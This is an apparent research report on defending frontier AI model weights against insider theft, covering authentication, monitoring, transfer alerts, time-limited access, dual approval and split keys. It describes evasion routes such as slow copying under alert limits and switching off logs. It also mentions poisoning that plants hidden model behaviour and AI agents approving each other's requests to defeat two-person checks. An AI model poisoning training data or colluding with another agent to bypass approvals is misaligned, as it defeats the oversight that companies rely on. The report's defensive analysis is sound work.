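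*Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) measured the same trade-off with a stronger trait. Its software uses a phone's camera to keep a running trust score and locks the phone when the score falls too low. In everyday use, one threshold locked out an intruder after an average of 9 seconds but wrongly locked the phone in 27 of 121 recordings of the owner. Part of the owner's face was hidden or out of view in 21 of those 27. A more lenient threshold reduced the wrongful lockouts to 10 but took 20 seconds to lock out the intruder. In controlled recordings, the software never wrongly locked the phone.

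Those failures also show that one false alarm in 150 days is an optimistic figure, because errors tend to repeat. Whatever hides a face one moment will probably still hide it the next. An employee with a bandaged hand would fail window after window, and the sequential test would raise an alarm every few minutes all day. If this happened to just 1% of staff on a given day, or two people in a company of 200, those two would produce more false alarms than everyone else combined. Missed detections repeat too, since an impostor who happens to type like the employee will keep passing.

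### Whether the alarm comes in time

A thief could copy about 24 gigabytes in 3.2 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That is a small part of a model whose weights run to terabytes, so the alarm would come in time. At 100 gigabits per second, which machines inside a data centre can reach, the thief could copy 2.4 terabytes.

The bigger problem is that a thief doesn't need to type for three minutes. A command to copy a directory may be 80 characters long and take 20 seconds to enter, and pasting it requires almost no typing. The transfer then runs by itself, with no further keystrokes to analyze. An intruder could also change a few lines of training code and leave before the software has finished its first window.

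Continuous authentication therefore works best against an intruder who doesn't know where the checkpoints are or which account can read them, because he will probably type for several minutes before he finds out. A colleague from the same team would already know, so a fresh login before each sensitive action is still the better defence against him.

### When AI agents write most of the code

An engineer who once typed code all day may now type a few prompts and let an AI agent write and run the code. The agent's output has no keystrokes, so the company shouldn't include it in her typing profile. Her prompts are still ordinary typing, similar to the sentences in the Keystroke Verification Challenge, but she types less than she used to.

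Less typing makes detection slower. If an engineer types one sentence-length prompt every ten minutes, and each has the 3% error rates of the earlier example, the sequential test needs about 32 minutes to detect an impostor instead of 3.2. That is enough time to copy 240 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The intruder might need only one prompt, because he could ask the agent to find the checkpoints and copy them, and that prompt would then be the only human behaviour to check.

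Engineers may also paste prompts or dictate them. Dictation gives the software a voice to compare, but that voice could be cloned. Requests that come from the agent itself need a different kind of check, because their timing doesn't depend on the employee.

### What an alarm should trigger

These checks are appealing mostly because they use a laptop's existing keyboard and mouse or trackpad and require nothing extra of staff. They could also detect someone taking over an unlocked session, when most other login checks are over, and may expose people who share an account. A North Korean worker who has used a hosted laptop since the first day would match his own profile. But if the company had each new employee type for ten minutes during an on-site identity check, it could compare that sample with later typing. If a stand-in attended the check and then handed over the laptop, the worker's typing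 would probably not match the sample.

The error rates are too high for these checks to grant or refuse access to weights. The best system in the Keystroke Verification Challenge would reject nearly half of genuine samples, even at a false match rate too high to meet NIST's limit. Most alarms will also be false. If someone takes over another person's session at the company once a year and there are 1.3 false alarms each working day, only about one alarm in 330 is real. Analysts who investigated every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

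An alarm can reasonably trigger a request for the security key and a fingerprint. An honest employee can comply in a few seconds, but an intruder who has only the unlocked laptop can't. The request should require more than a touch, since the employee may have left the key plugged in. The software should also pause large transfers until the employee responds, or an intruder could ignore the request and keep copying.

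Even signals that are cheap to collect can invade employees' privacy. Software that records which keys people press can capture passwords and private messages, and Stragapede and colleagues note that researchers have used typing to predict people's gender, age, emotions and native language. The company can reduce the risk by calculating the scores on the laptop and sending only those to the server, but malware on the laptop could then send false scores. An insider who uses her own account will match her profile wherever the scores are calculated.

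## Monitoring staff after login

Unlike authentication, monitoring after login checks whether an account's actions are ones the company would expect, regardless of who is using it. An unexpected action could come from an insider willingly misusing their access, a thief with a stolen session or an honest employee with an unusual task, so someone has to find out which.

Suppose an engineer who tests new models has permission to read checkpoints, and most weeks he copies one from the weight store to a test server. One evening he copies a two-terabyte checkpoint as usual, then starts sending it from the test server to his own cloud account. His login is valid, and the first copy is part of his job.

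### Logs, recordings and transfer alerts

The weight store's log records the first copy, but the entry looks like entries from earlier weeks. There is a record of the second copy only if the test server or the network also keeps a log, so the company needs records from every machine that can hold weights.

The engineer, or an administrator helping him, must not be able to edit these records afterwards. One protection is to chain the entries together with a hash function:

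hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Each hash in the log depends on all the earlier entries, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain. The server should therefore send its latest hash every few minutes to a separate system that other people run. This exposes later tampering, but it can't show that the software recorded an event correctly.

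Session recording captures the commands someone types or a video of their screen. A recording of the engineer's session might contain the command that names his cloud account, which would be strong evidence. If he hid the command in a script called "nightly_test", the recording would contain only the script's name. Few companies could watch everything, because 200 staff working six hours each produce 1,200 hours of video a day. Recordings are mainly useful for investigating an alert from another source.

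A transfer alert triggers when the amount of data leaving a machine exceeds a limit, and it works on encrypted data too because encryption doesn't hide the volume. Suppose the test server normally sends 5 gigabytes a day outside the company and the limit is 50 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, the engineer's copy would take about four and a half hours, but it would pass the limit within seven minutes, when only about 2% of the checkpoint had left. An automatic block at that point would keep most of the file from leaving. If the alert only sent an email that an analyst read the next morning, the copy would already have finished.

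### Decoy files

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or service that nobody needs for their work, such as a fake checkpoint with a tempting name. Opening one is grounds for suspicion, but Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Suspicion Adds Up* that honest staff sometimes open decoys by accident, while a malicious insider may recognise and avoid them. They use a mathematical model to compare raising an alarm at the first contact with waiting for a second or third.

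Suppose, as a simplified example, that an honest employee touches a decoy once every 100 weeks on average and a malicious one does so once a week, with contacts at random times. Over four weeks, an alarm triggered by the first contact would have a 98% chance (1 − e⁻⁴) of catching the malicious employee, but it would also falsely flag 39 of every 1,000 honest staff. Waiting for a second contact would lower the chance of detection to 91% and the false alarms to fewer than one per 1,000 honest staff.

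A thief may need only one successful copy of the weights. Mehrani and colleagues find that detection at the first contact can be better when an undetected insider does much more harm than a false accusation, which is plausible for frontier weights. The company can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to the first contact with a quiet question instead of an accusation. These results come from a model with assumed contact rates, and a company would have to measure its own.

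Our engineer would probably never touch a decoy, because he already knows which checkpoint he wants. Decoys work better against people who have to search, such as an outsider with stolen credentials.

### Models of normal activity

User behaviour analytics software learns what each person normally does and scores departures from it. The simplest score, like the typing formula described earlier, divides the gap between this week's activity and the person's average by how much that activity usually varies. If the engineer normally reads two terabytes of checkpoints a week, and the stolen checkpoint is part of this week's two terabytes, his score is zero. A new colleague who read the same file might set off an alarm. An insider who plans ahead can also increase his activity slowly, so that his average rises with it.

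Google has used a more elaborate system, Facade, since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe two kinds of neural network. One turns facts about the employee, such as role, team, projects and meetings, into an embedding. The other does the same for the action, mainly using a list of who has opened that document or database before. The anomaly score is the distance between the two:

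score = 1 − cos(employee, action)

Google has few real insider attacks to learn from, so it trains Facade on ordinary events, which it assumes are innocent, and on artificial pairings of people with resources they never accessed. Facade can then flag a single odd access, such as someone in advertising opening a chip design, without waiting for a large download.

Facade also discards a high-scoring event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because a shared business reason is likely. This suppresses many false alarms, but it would also discard our engineer's event if his whole team opened the new checkpoint that week. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that a rogue or compromised account behaves unusually for its role. The engineer's first copy is not unusual for his role, so the transfer alert is the best chance of catching him.

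### Results on simulated staff

Companies rarely share records of their own insiders, so most researchers test detectors on the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It simulates a company's logons, emails, web browsing, file access and use of removable drives. Release r4.2 contains about 32.8 million events from 1,000 simulated employees, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Experts inserted roughly 7,300 malicious events and attributed them to 70 of these employees.

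In r4.2, 7% of the staff are malicious, which makes a detector's alerts look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. If a detector flagged 90% of malicious staff and 1% of innocent staff, 87% of the people it flagged in r4.2 would be malicious. If only one employee in 1,000 were malicious, the figure would be 8%.

The simulated innocent staff are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues say that real employees vary far more than CERT's random sampling suggests, so tests on CERT may understate false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the dataset has no chat threads, code-review records or trails of someone gathering data in stages before taking it. An AI company would look for signs of a stolen checkpoint in such records. *Chimera* (2025) links unrealistic data to high false alarm rates and poor performance when detectors move to other organisations.

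Assigning days to the training and test sets at random can inflate results further. One day of an insider's theft may end up in the training set and the next in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise a case it has already seen. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that random splits mix future behaviour into the training data, which no company could do with a detector in actual use.

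Studies of other kinds of attack have measured how random splitting changes a detector's scores. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), 45.8% of the rows in a random test set had a near-copy in the training set. Holding out whole files instead lowered the detector's macro-F1, a summary of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.31. For attacks on internet-connected devices, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that random splitting raised the share of attacks detected from 80% to 94% with one set of inputs. With another set, it lowered the share of alerts that were correct from 87% to 73%, so random splitting doesn't inflate every measure.

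*Insight-LLM* uses a stricter design on CERT, training on data from 2010 and testing on the first half of 2011. This keeps later data out of the training set, but the same employees appear in both periods. Keeping each person's data in only one of the two sets matters most when there are few insiders. Release r6.2 has only five, and the training set in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) includes 339 malicious sequences from that release. Splitting these by sequence can put the same insider in both the training and test sets.

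Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model only on employees with no recorded misuse. The model reads each day's activity as text, and the score is its average surprise at each piece of text:

score = average of −log p(next piece of text)

Angdembay reports the AUROC, the chance that a random day of misuse scores higher than a random normal day. Guessing would give 0.5. The full score's AUROC was only 0.663 on r4.2, partly because the score included surprise at the employee's profile, such as their department and simulated personality. Counting only surprise at behaviour raised the AUROC to 0.843, or 0.851 when comparing each insider's misuse with their own normal days.

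Even then, the model rated the same behaviour as more surprising when Angdembay attached another employee's profile to a day's activity. Part of an alert may therefore reflect who the employee is rather than what they did. Analysts may also be unable to get a reliable explanation of an alert from the model. Five internal features that the model relied on were more active during misuse, but it relied on them no more on those days than on matched normal days.

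Requiring several kinds of evidence can reduce false alerts. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) combined behaviour, email and sequences of events, and cut false alerts on the CERT r4.2 dataset from about 80 a day to 6. The paper describes CERT as data from a real enterprise, but it is synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on real staff.

### Results on real staff

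The best evidence from a real workforce comes from Google. Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade, the company's system for detecting insider threats, by mixing simulated attacks into the activity of more than 100,000 employees, who take tens of billions of actions a year. They report that Facade finds attackers while flagging fewer than 0.01% of innocent users a day. For single events, such as one improper look at a sensitive document, they report a false alarm rate as low as 0.0003%.

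A false alarm rate of 0.01% a day would produce ten false alerts a day among 100,000 people, which matches Google's limit of ten investigations a day. The lower rate matters because companies record so many events. At 10 million events a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts, and a rate of 0.0003% would produce 30.

These are Google's own figures, from a test that used real innocent staff but simulated attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues also accept that such a strict threshold misses more attacks. Facade did uncover unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks, including early reconnaissance by offensive security staff. A smaller AI company might not match these rates, because it would have less data to train on and more people whose work changes from month to month.

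Two other sources report how often alerts in real use were correct, though neither is specific to insiders. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft system and judged 80% of them correct. In *ADR* (2026), analysts reviewed alerts about employees' AI agents and found that 34% were true, 17% were accurate but harmless (mostly the company's own security testing), and 49% were false. These percentages don't measure how many attacks produced no alert.

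### Why so few alerts are true

In an illustrative example, software scores each of 1,000 staff once a week and flags 1% of innocent people each time. One employee is malicious for four weeks of the year, and the software has a 90% chance of flagging him in each of those weeks.

False alerts: 1,000 × 52 × 0.01 ≈ 520 a year

True alerts: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 a year

Share of alerts that are true: 3.6 ÷ 523.6 ≈ 0.7%

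The software will almost certainly flag a malicious employee at least once, but analysts will receive about 144 false alerts for every true one. At ten alerts a week, they may still be able to check them all. However, after months of alerts with innocent explanations, they could accept a false explanation from the malicious employee.

A 90% detection rate is also optimistic. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, Angdembay's best AUROC of 0.851 would mean detecting only about 20% of misuse days at a 1% false alarm rate. If a weekly check did no better, the company could expect 0.8 true alerts a year instead of 3.6.

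Software that detects 90% of real threats could flag only about 1 innocent person in 14,000 each week if half its alerts are to be correct. A general behaviour score is unlikely to be that precise. A rule about a rare action can meet that limit more easily, because most staff never do anything that could trigger it.

Suppose the same company makes 100 legitimate exports of weights a year. Each has an approved request, but five of the requests go missing or contain the wrong file name. An insider also makes one export without a request. The table compares the rules.

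| Rule | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly score for everyone, 1% false alarms | 520 | 3.6 | 0.7% |
| Weekly score for everyone, 0.01% false alarms, same detection rate | 5.2 | 3.6 | 41% |
| Alert on every export | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Alert on exports without a matching request | 5 | 1 | 17% |

The second row is optimistic, because a stricter threshold would also miss more malicious weeks. Alerts on every export are nearly always false too, but there are only two a week, and the analyst can resolve each in a few minutes by asking the engineer and whoever approved the request. A vague alert that someone's week was unusual could take days to resolve.

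The export rule covers only the routes the company thought of. Our engineer never used the export tool, since he already had a legitimate copy on a test server. The company would need a similar rule for any large transfer from a machine that holds weights.

Analysts also weaken detection rules over time by adding exceptions for whatever causes false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in rule collections. An old exception for a backup job could hide an insider who disguises a copy of the weights as a backup, so each exception should have an owner and an expiry date.

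### What monitoring misses

**Slow copying.** If the alert limit is 50 gigabytes a day and normal traffic is 5, the engineer could send an extra 45 a day and finish in 44 days without an alert. A second limit of 300 gigabytes over any 30 days would extend this to about 400 days, by which time the model might be out of date. The company should add up transfers by person and by checkpoint as well as by machine, because otherwise he could split the copying among several servers. A physical cap on bandwidth would limit him even if he disabled the alerts.

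Logs do not record what an engineer remembers about a model's architecture or training method and takes elsewhere. The company can only limit how many people learn each secret and rely on contracts and the courts afterwards.

**Photographs.** Photographing a screen with a phone leaves no entry in the company's logs, but it is a slow way to copy weights. If the screen showed machine-readable codes of 3 kilobytes each, changing 30 times a second, copying two terabytes would take 257 days of continuous filming. Photographs are much better suited to copying passwords, diagrams and short pieces of code. Banning phones from the most sensitive rooms helps if someone enforces the ban.

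An administrator who controls the logs may be able to switch off recording before copying a file, which leaves no entry to tamper with. A separate team should therefore run the log server and treat any gap in the records as an alert. Nobody should be able to silence alerts about their own account. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* recommends stringent monitoring of privileged users for their own sake.

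**Small changes to a model.** In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An upload that small would not trigger transfer alerts. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where training data came from. These would let investigators trace a change to an account, but someone would still have to examine the data before training or notice the model misbehaving.

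### From an alert to a decision

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026. It first published the guide in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The guide advises organisations to form a group from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams to assess worrying behaviour (Security Today, *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*, 2026).

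Combining information from these teams can make an alert much more informative. In the illustrative company, 0.7% of weekly alerts are true. If staff who had just resigned were 20 times as likely as others to be stealing data, about 12% of alerts about them would be true, and the other 88% would flag innocent people. xAI's allegation that Xuechen Li copied files days before he resigned fits this pattern, although a company would have had to review his activity from before the resignation to find the copying.

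For involuntary departures, CISA's guide also recommends that managers coordinate with IT and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment and prevent the person from returning without an escort. If the person has access to weights, the company should end their open sessions and revoke their stored tokens at the moment it tells them they are losing their job, since both can keep working after a password is disabled.

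Accounts of the AI section in CISA's insider threat guide differ. Security Today reports that it warns insiders could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) describes a narrower section about the use of AI to deceive employees. Either way, CISA wrote the guide for organisations of every kind, and it does not replace controls designed specifically to protect model weights.

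Security Today also reports research cited by CISA that put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. The engineer's copy takes less than five hours, so automatic limits have to stop the transfer before the specialists decide what it meant. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* also lists the aim of working with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour before they act, which software can't do. An employee with money troubles is more likely to accept help from an employer he trusts.

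### Effects on staff

Monitoring can damage trust. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White et al., 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring increased stress. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

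Monitoring staff may encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues found that monitored workers were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

Both studies looked at monitoring of ordinary work, and neither tested alerts on systems that store model weights. Staff would probably accept a log of who opened a checkpoint more readily than software that takes screenshots every few minutes, which favours monitoring a few systems closely over monitoring everything lightly. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes something similar, ranging from periodic checks for ordinary staff to intensive monitoring of those who use the most restricted systems.

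### Legal limits

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data. This would rule out software that looks for resentment in employees' faces, voices or typing rhythm. There is an exception for medical and safety reasons, but the European Commission's guidelines limit safety to protecting life and health, not property from theft, so an AI company couldn't use the exception to guard weights. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover analysis of the wording of emails, because text alone isn't biometric data, but data protection law still applies.

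The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. Employers that use these systems will have to ensure human oversight and tell staff about them, among other duties. User behaviour analytics could count as high-risk, especially if managers use the scores in decisions about discipline or dismissal.

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring and must collect no more than its purpose requires. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, including software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that national courts must consider whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Recording sessions only on machines that hold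 weights would be easier to justify than recording every laptop. German works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff.

US law gives employers more freedom. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but has exceptions for consent and some business uses. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and get their acknowledgement. Federal labour law bars employers from spying on union organising, so a company that searches its logs for leaks of weights can't use the same searches to find out who is forming a union.

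## Second approvers, time-limited access and software acting for staff

Monitoring can react only after someone has started to misuse their access. A company can prevent some misuse by giving people less access for less time and by requiring a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions. These limits apply equally to thieves and willing insiders, so the company doesn't have to work out which it is facing. They are harder to apply to scripts and AI agents, which often work under an employee's account.

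### Access that expires

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions that its current task requires. In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from five countries told organisations that use AI agents to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*. The same rule suits people, since an engineer who has to test one checkpoint on Tuesday afternoon doesn't need permission to open the others, copy it or use it again on Wednesday.

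Many companies instead grant standing access, which lasts until someone remembers to remove it. Time-limited access, also called just-in-time access, replaces it with short grants:

1. The engineer requests a particular checkpoint, operation and length of time.
2. She gives a reason, ideally by citing a project that someone else has recorded.
3. Software approves routine requests against fixed rules, and a person decides the rest.
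4. The system issues a credential that works only for the approved operation.
5. The credential expires without anyone having to revoke it.
6. Someone later compares what she did with what she asked for.

Suppose 200 staff have standing access to the weights. A thief who steals any of their credentials can use it at once. If the company switches to 40 four-hour grants a week, the average number of accounts with live access at any moment falls to

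40 × 4 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.95.

A thief can wait for an employee to be granted access or request it in the employee's name, though the employee or the approver may notice the request. An insider willing to misuse access can usually think of a plausible reason to request it. Like a session, a grant should also limit how much data can be copied, because even four hours may be enough to copy a model.

NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* notes that just-in-time access is still far from universal. Some companies keep standing access so that engineers can repair outages at night. A company can instead set up an emergency account that opens immediately but alerts several people and requires a review the next morning. If staff use it every week, the ordinary request process is probably too slow.

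Permissions also accumulate as people change teams or connect new tools. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* (Kovalsky) calls this "authority drift" when it happens to AI agents. Removing permissions that an account hasn't used for 90 days reverses some of this accumulation, and probably works better than asking managers to confirm long lists of permissions they don't recognise.

### Two people for one action

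Dual authorisation, which the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires for critical operations, is a rule that an action happens only if two authorised people approve it. Suppose an engineer needs to copy a checkpoint to a second data centre:

1. She submits a request that names the checkpoint, destination and deadline, and signs it with her security key.
2. The approval system confirms that she may make such a request and sends it to someone else.
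3. The approver reads it on his own device, checks the reason against the project's records and signs the same request with his own key.
4. The storage system checks that the two signatures come from different people and cover the same request, then makes the copy.
5. The system logs the request with both signatures and refuses to accept them again.

In simplified form, each person signs

approval = Sign(private key, H(checkpoint ‖ destination ‖ deadline ‖ request number))

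If the engineer changes the destination after the approver has signed, the hash changes and the approver's signature no longer matches. An ordinary FIDO2 key can sign this kind of approval if the server uses the hash as the challenge.

Some approval systems only record that someone approved a ticket. An engineer who already has permission to copy the checkpoint can ignore the ticket, so the storage system itself has to enforce the approval requirement.

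### Splitting a key between custodians

Whoever controls the software that enforces a workflow rule can change the rule. A company can make the rule harder to bypass by encrypting the checkpoint and splitting the decryption key among n custodians, so that any k of them can use it but fewer can't. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) introduced the standard method.

When k is 2, the method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. The company treats the key as a number s, picks a random slope a, and gives custodian number i the share

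shareᵢ = s + a × i (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. If s is 42, a is 15 and p is 101, the first three custodians get 57, 72 and 87. Custodians 1 and 3 can calculate that the slope is (87 − 57) ÷ 2 = 15, so the key is 57 − 15 = 42. Custodian 1 learns nothing about the key from her share alone, because each of the 101 possible keys fits it with exactly one slope. For a larger k, the company uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

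Raising k reduces availability. If each of five custodians is independently reachable 90% of the time, at least two are reachable 99.95% of the time, but all five are reachable only 59% of the time.

In the basic method, custodians combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep the whole key. One remedy is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the key and uses it only after enough custodians insert their cards. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, protects its master signing key this way and requires at least three of a site's seven cardholders. Another remedy is threshold cryptography, in which each custodian's device does part of the calculation and the complete key never exists in one place.

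Split keys suit rare operations, such as opening a backup, moving a checkpoint or signing new training software. An inference server needs the decrypted weights all day, so anyone who can read its memory can copy them without any custodian's approval. The table compares what an administrator could do under each rule.

| Administrator's power | Under a workflow rule | With a split key |
|---|---|---|
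| Change the rule or the list of approvers | Can let one person approve alone | Can't reduce the number of shares an existing key needs |
| Reset colleagues' logins | Can log in as the second approver | Gains nothing if the shares are on custodians' own cards |
| Read the storage drives directly | Can copy an unencrypted checkpoint | Gets only encrypted data |
| Change what approvers see | Can get approval for a different action | Can do the same |
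| Control the machine that does the approved work | Can copy the weights once they are there | Can do the same, and can copy the key if custodians reassemble it there |

The company can narrow the gap by requiring two approvals to change the approval rule, the list of approvers or anyone's credentials. It should also not give any one person administrator rights over both storage and approvals.

### Twenty custodians

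In an illustrative example, 20 people hold shares of a key, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of compromising each of them in a given year, whether by theft, bribery or threats. If one share were enough to use the key, the attacker's chance of success would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the key needs two shares, the chance is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

Requiring three shares lowers it to 0.1%. Requiring two shares but cutting the number of custodians to five has the same effect and is less trouble.

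Stolen shares keep working, however, so an attacker who collects them over five years has a 26% chance of getting two if the company never replaces them. The company can issue new shares of the same key by choosing a new random slope, and old shares don't work with the new ones. The five-year chance falls to about 8% if the company does this every year, custodians destroy their old shares, and the attacker has to start again each time.

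All these figures assume that custodians are compromised independently. Suppose instead that they all use the same laptop model, and that each year there is a further 1% chance that an attacker infects all 20 laptops through a software update. The attacker's chance of getting two shares rises from 1.7% to 2.7%, and the chance of getting three rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Even requiring all 20 shares would leave at least a 1% chance of failure each year, so giving custodians different devices would help more than adding approvers.

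Shared managers have a similar effect. If the 20 custodians report to four managers, and each manager has a 1% chance of being willing and able to make two subordinates approve something improper, the managers alone create a 3.9% risk.

An insider who needs a second approver can choose whom to approach. He may know which colleagues have debts or grievances and which approve requests without checking them, so multiplying two people's small probabilities of misconduct understates the risk. But to recruit a colleague, he has to reveal his plan to someone who may report him, a risk he wouldn't face if he could act alone.

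### How second checks have failed

Banks, nuclear forces and software companies have long relied on second checks. Nobody knows how many thefts and accidents these checks have prevented, and failures get most of the publicity, so the cases below can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Banks commonly have one employee enter a payment and another approve it. In February 2016 hackers sent fraudulent instructions from Bangladesh's central bank over SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages. They tried to steal almost $1 billion and got $81 million. SWIFT warned that year that attackers in such cases had obtained logins that could create, approve and submit messages. A second approval doesn't stop an intruder who holds both logins. One transfer failed because Deutsche Bank, which was passing it on, queried a misspelt name. Its staff were a more independent check because they worked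 on systems the hackers didn't control.

In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to sign each transfer. The hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had altered the web interface so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different transaction. All the signers relied on the same interface, so adding more of them would not have helped much.

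In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked what the missiles carried, but nobody noticed the warheads for about a day and a half. The political scientist Scott Sagan had described the underlying problem in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he argued that people may take less care when they expect someone else to check, and that every extra guard is also another potential insider.

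Code review is the closest equivalent to the check an AI company needs against sabotage. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues gave 146 people code with a common flaw, and 60 of them couldn't find it even after being told it was there. An insider who wanted to alter a model would presumably make the change harder to spot than these flaws. A second reviewer makes sabotage riskier for the insider but can't guarantee the code is safe.

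### Making the second approval count

The company can assign approvers at random, so that an insider can't send every request to a friend. If one of 19 possible approvers is an accomplice, a request has about a 5% chance of reaching him. But if the insider can withdraw a request and submit it again, the chance rises to about 42% over ten attempts, so the system should keep the same approver for repeated requests. Random assignment works less well when few people understand the project. If only five people are qualified to judge the request and one is an accomplice, the chance is 20% on the first attempt.

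Each approver should use a separate device, preferably of a different make and under different administrators. Separate devices wouldn't have protected Bybit's signers, who relied on a shared interface, so each device also has to show exactly what it is about to sign. For a weight export, it should show the checkpoint, the amount of data and the destination in plain language. Since most security keys have no screen, a company could give approvers a locked-down tablet that runs only the approval software and generates the description from the request itself.

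These measures do not ensure that approvers read the description. To check, the company can plant improper requests and count how many are accepted. If approvers reject all 60 requests planted in a year, then by the rule of three the company can be 95% confident that they accept no more than 5% of improper requests, provided real improper requests are no harder to spot than the planted ones. Approvers also need enough time, so it is better to require a second person's approval for two exports a week than for every file that anyone opens.

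### Scripts and agents using a person's account

Software makes many of the requests at an AI company. Scheduled scripts move checkpoints, test jobs run overnight, and AI agents use tools to carry out actions that a language model chooses. The quickest way to set up an agent is often to give it an employee's login or token, and NIST says this has become common.

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when a software agent acts through an employee's account, the log may show that the account opened a file but not whether the employee or the agent did it. This undermines one of the main benefits of a strong login, which is that it makes it harder for a willing insider to blame a stolen password, because she can now blame the agent instead. An honest engineer may also be unable to prove that a mistake was her agent's.

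Shared tokens are also easy to steal, because people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that companies had connected to their customer records. They used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kovalsky of the security company Netskope. NIST (2026) has since finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

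When an engineer leaves the company, closing her account may stop any script that runs under her personal token. This tempts administrators to leave the account open.

Agents can also defeat dual authorisation. Suppose two engineers each let an agent handle routine requests. One agent asks to copy a checkpoint and the other approves, so the log contains two employees' names although neither considered the request. If both agents use the same model, they may also miss the same problems. An approval should therefore require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint and a touch on the approver's security key.

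People may still approve an agent's requests without reading them. NIST compares this to the fatigue that repeated login prompts cause. If an engineer's agents ask for permission 300 times a day, reviewing each request for 30 seconds would take two and a half hours.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a hazard of reviewing code written by agents. They also note that reviewers judge changes one at a time and may miss their combined effect. They analyze a generic AI developer and don't measure how often either problem occurs.

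### Separate identities for software

NIST's answer is to give each agent its own identity. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence set out the open questions in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One question was how to connect an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They helped shape the ten principles that NIST published that October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, an agent has an identity distinct from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and it can't alter the record of its actions.

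A workload identity belongs to a running program instead of a person. SPIRE, an implementation of the open SPIFFE framework for workload identities, verifies a program and then issues it a signed identity document. The document soon expires and SPIRE replaces it automatically, so nobody has to store a long-lived password in a file. An administrator who controls SPIRE could issue a false identity, so changes to its rules also need a second approval.

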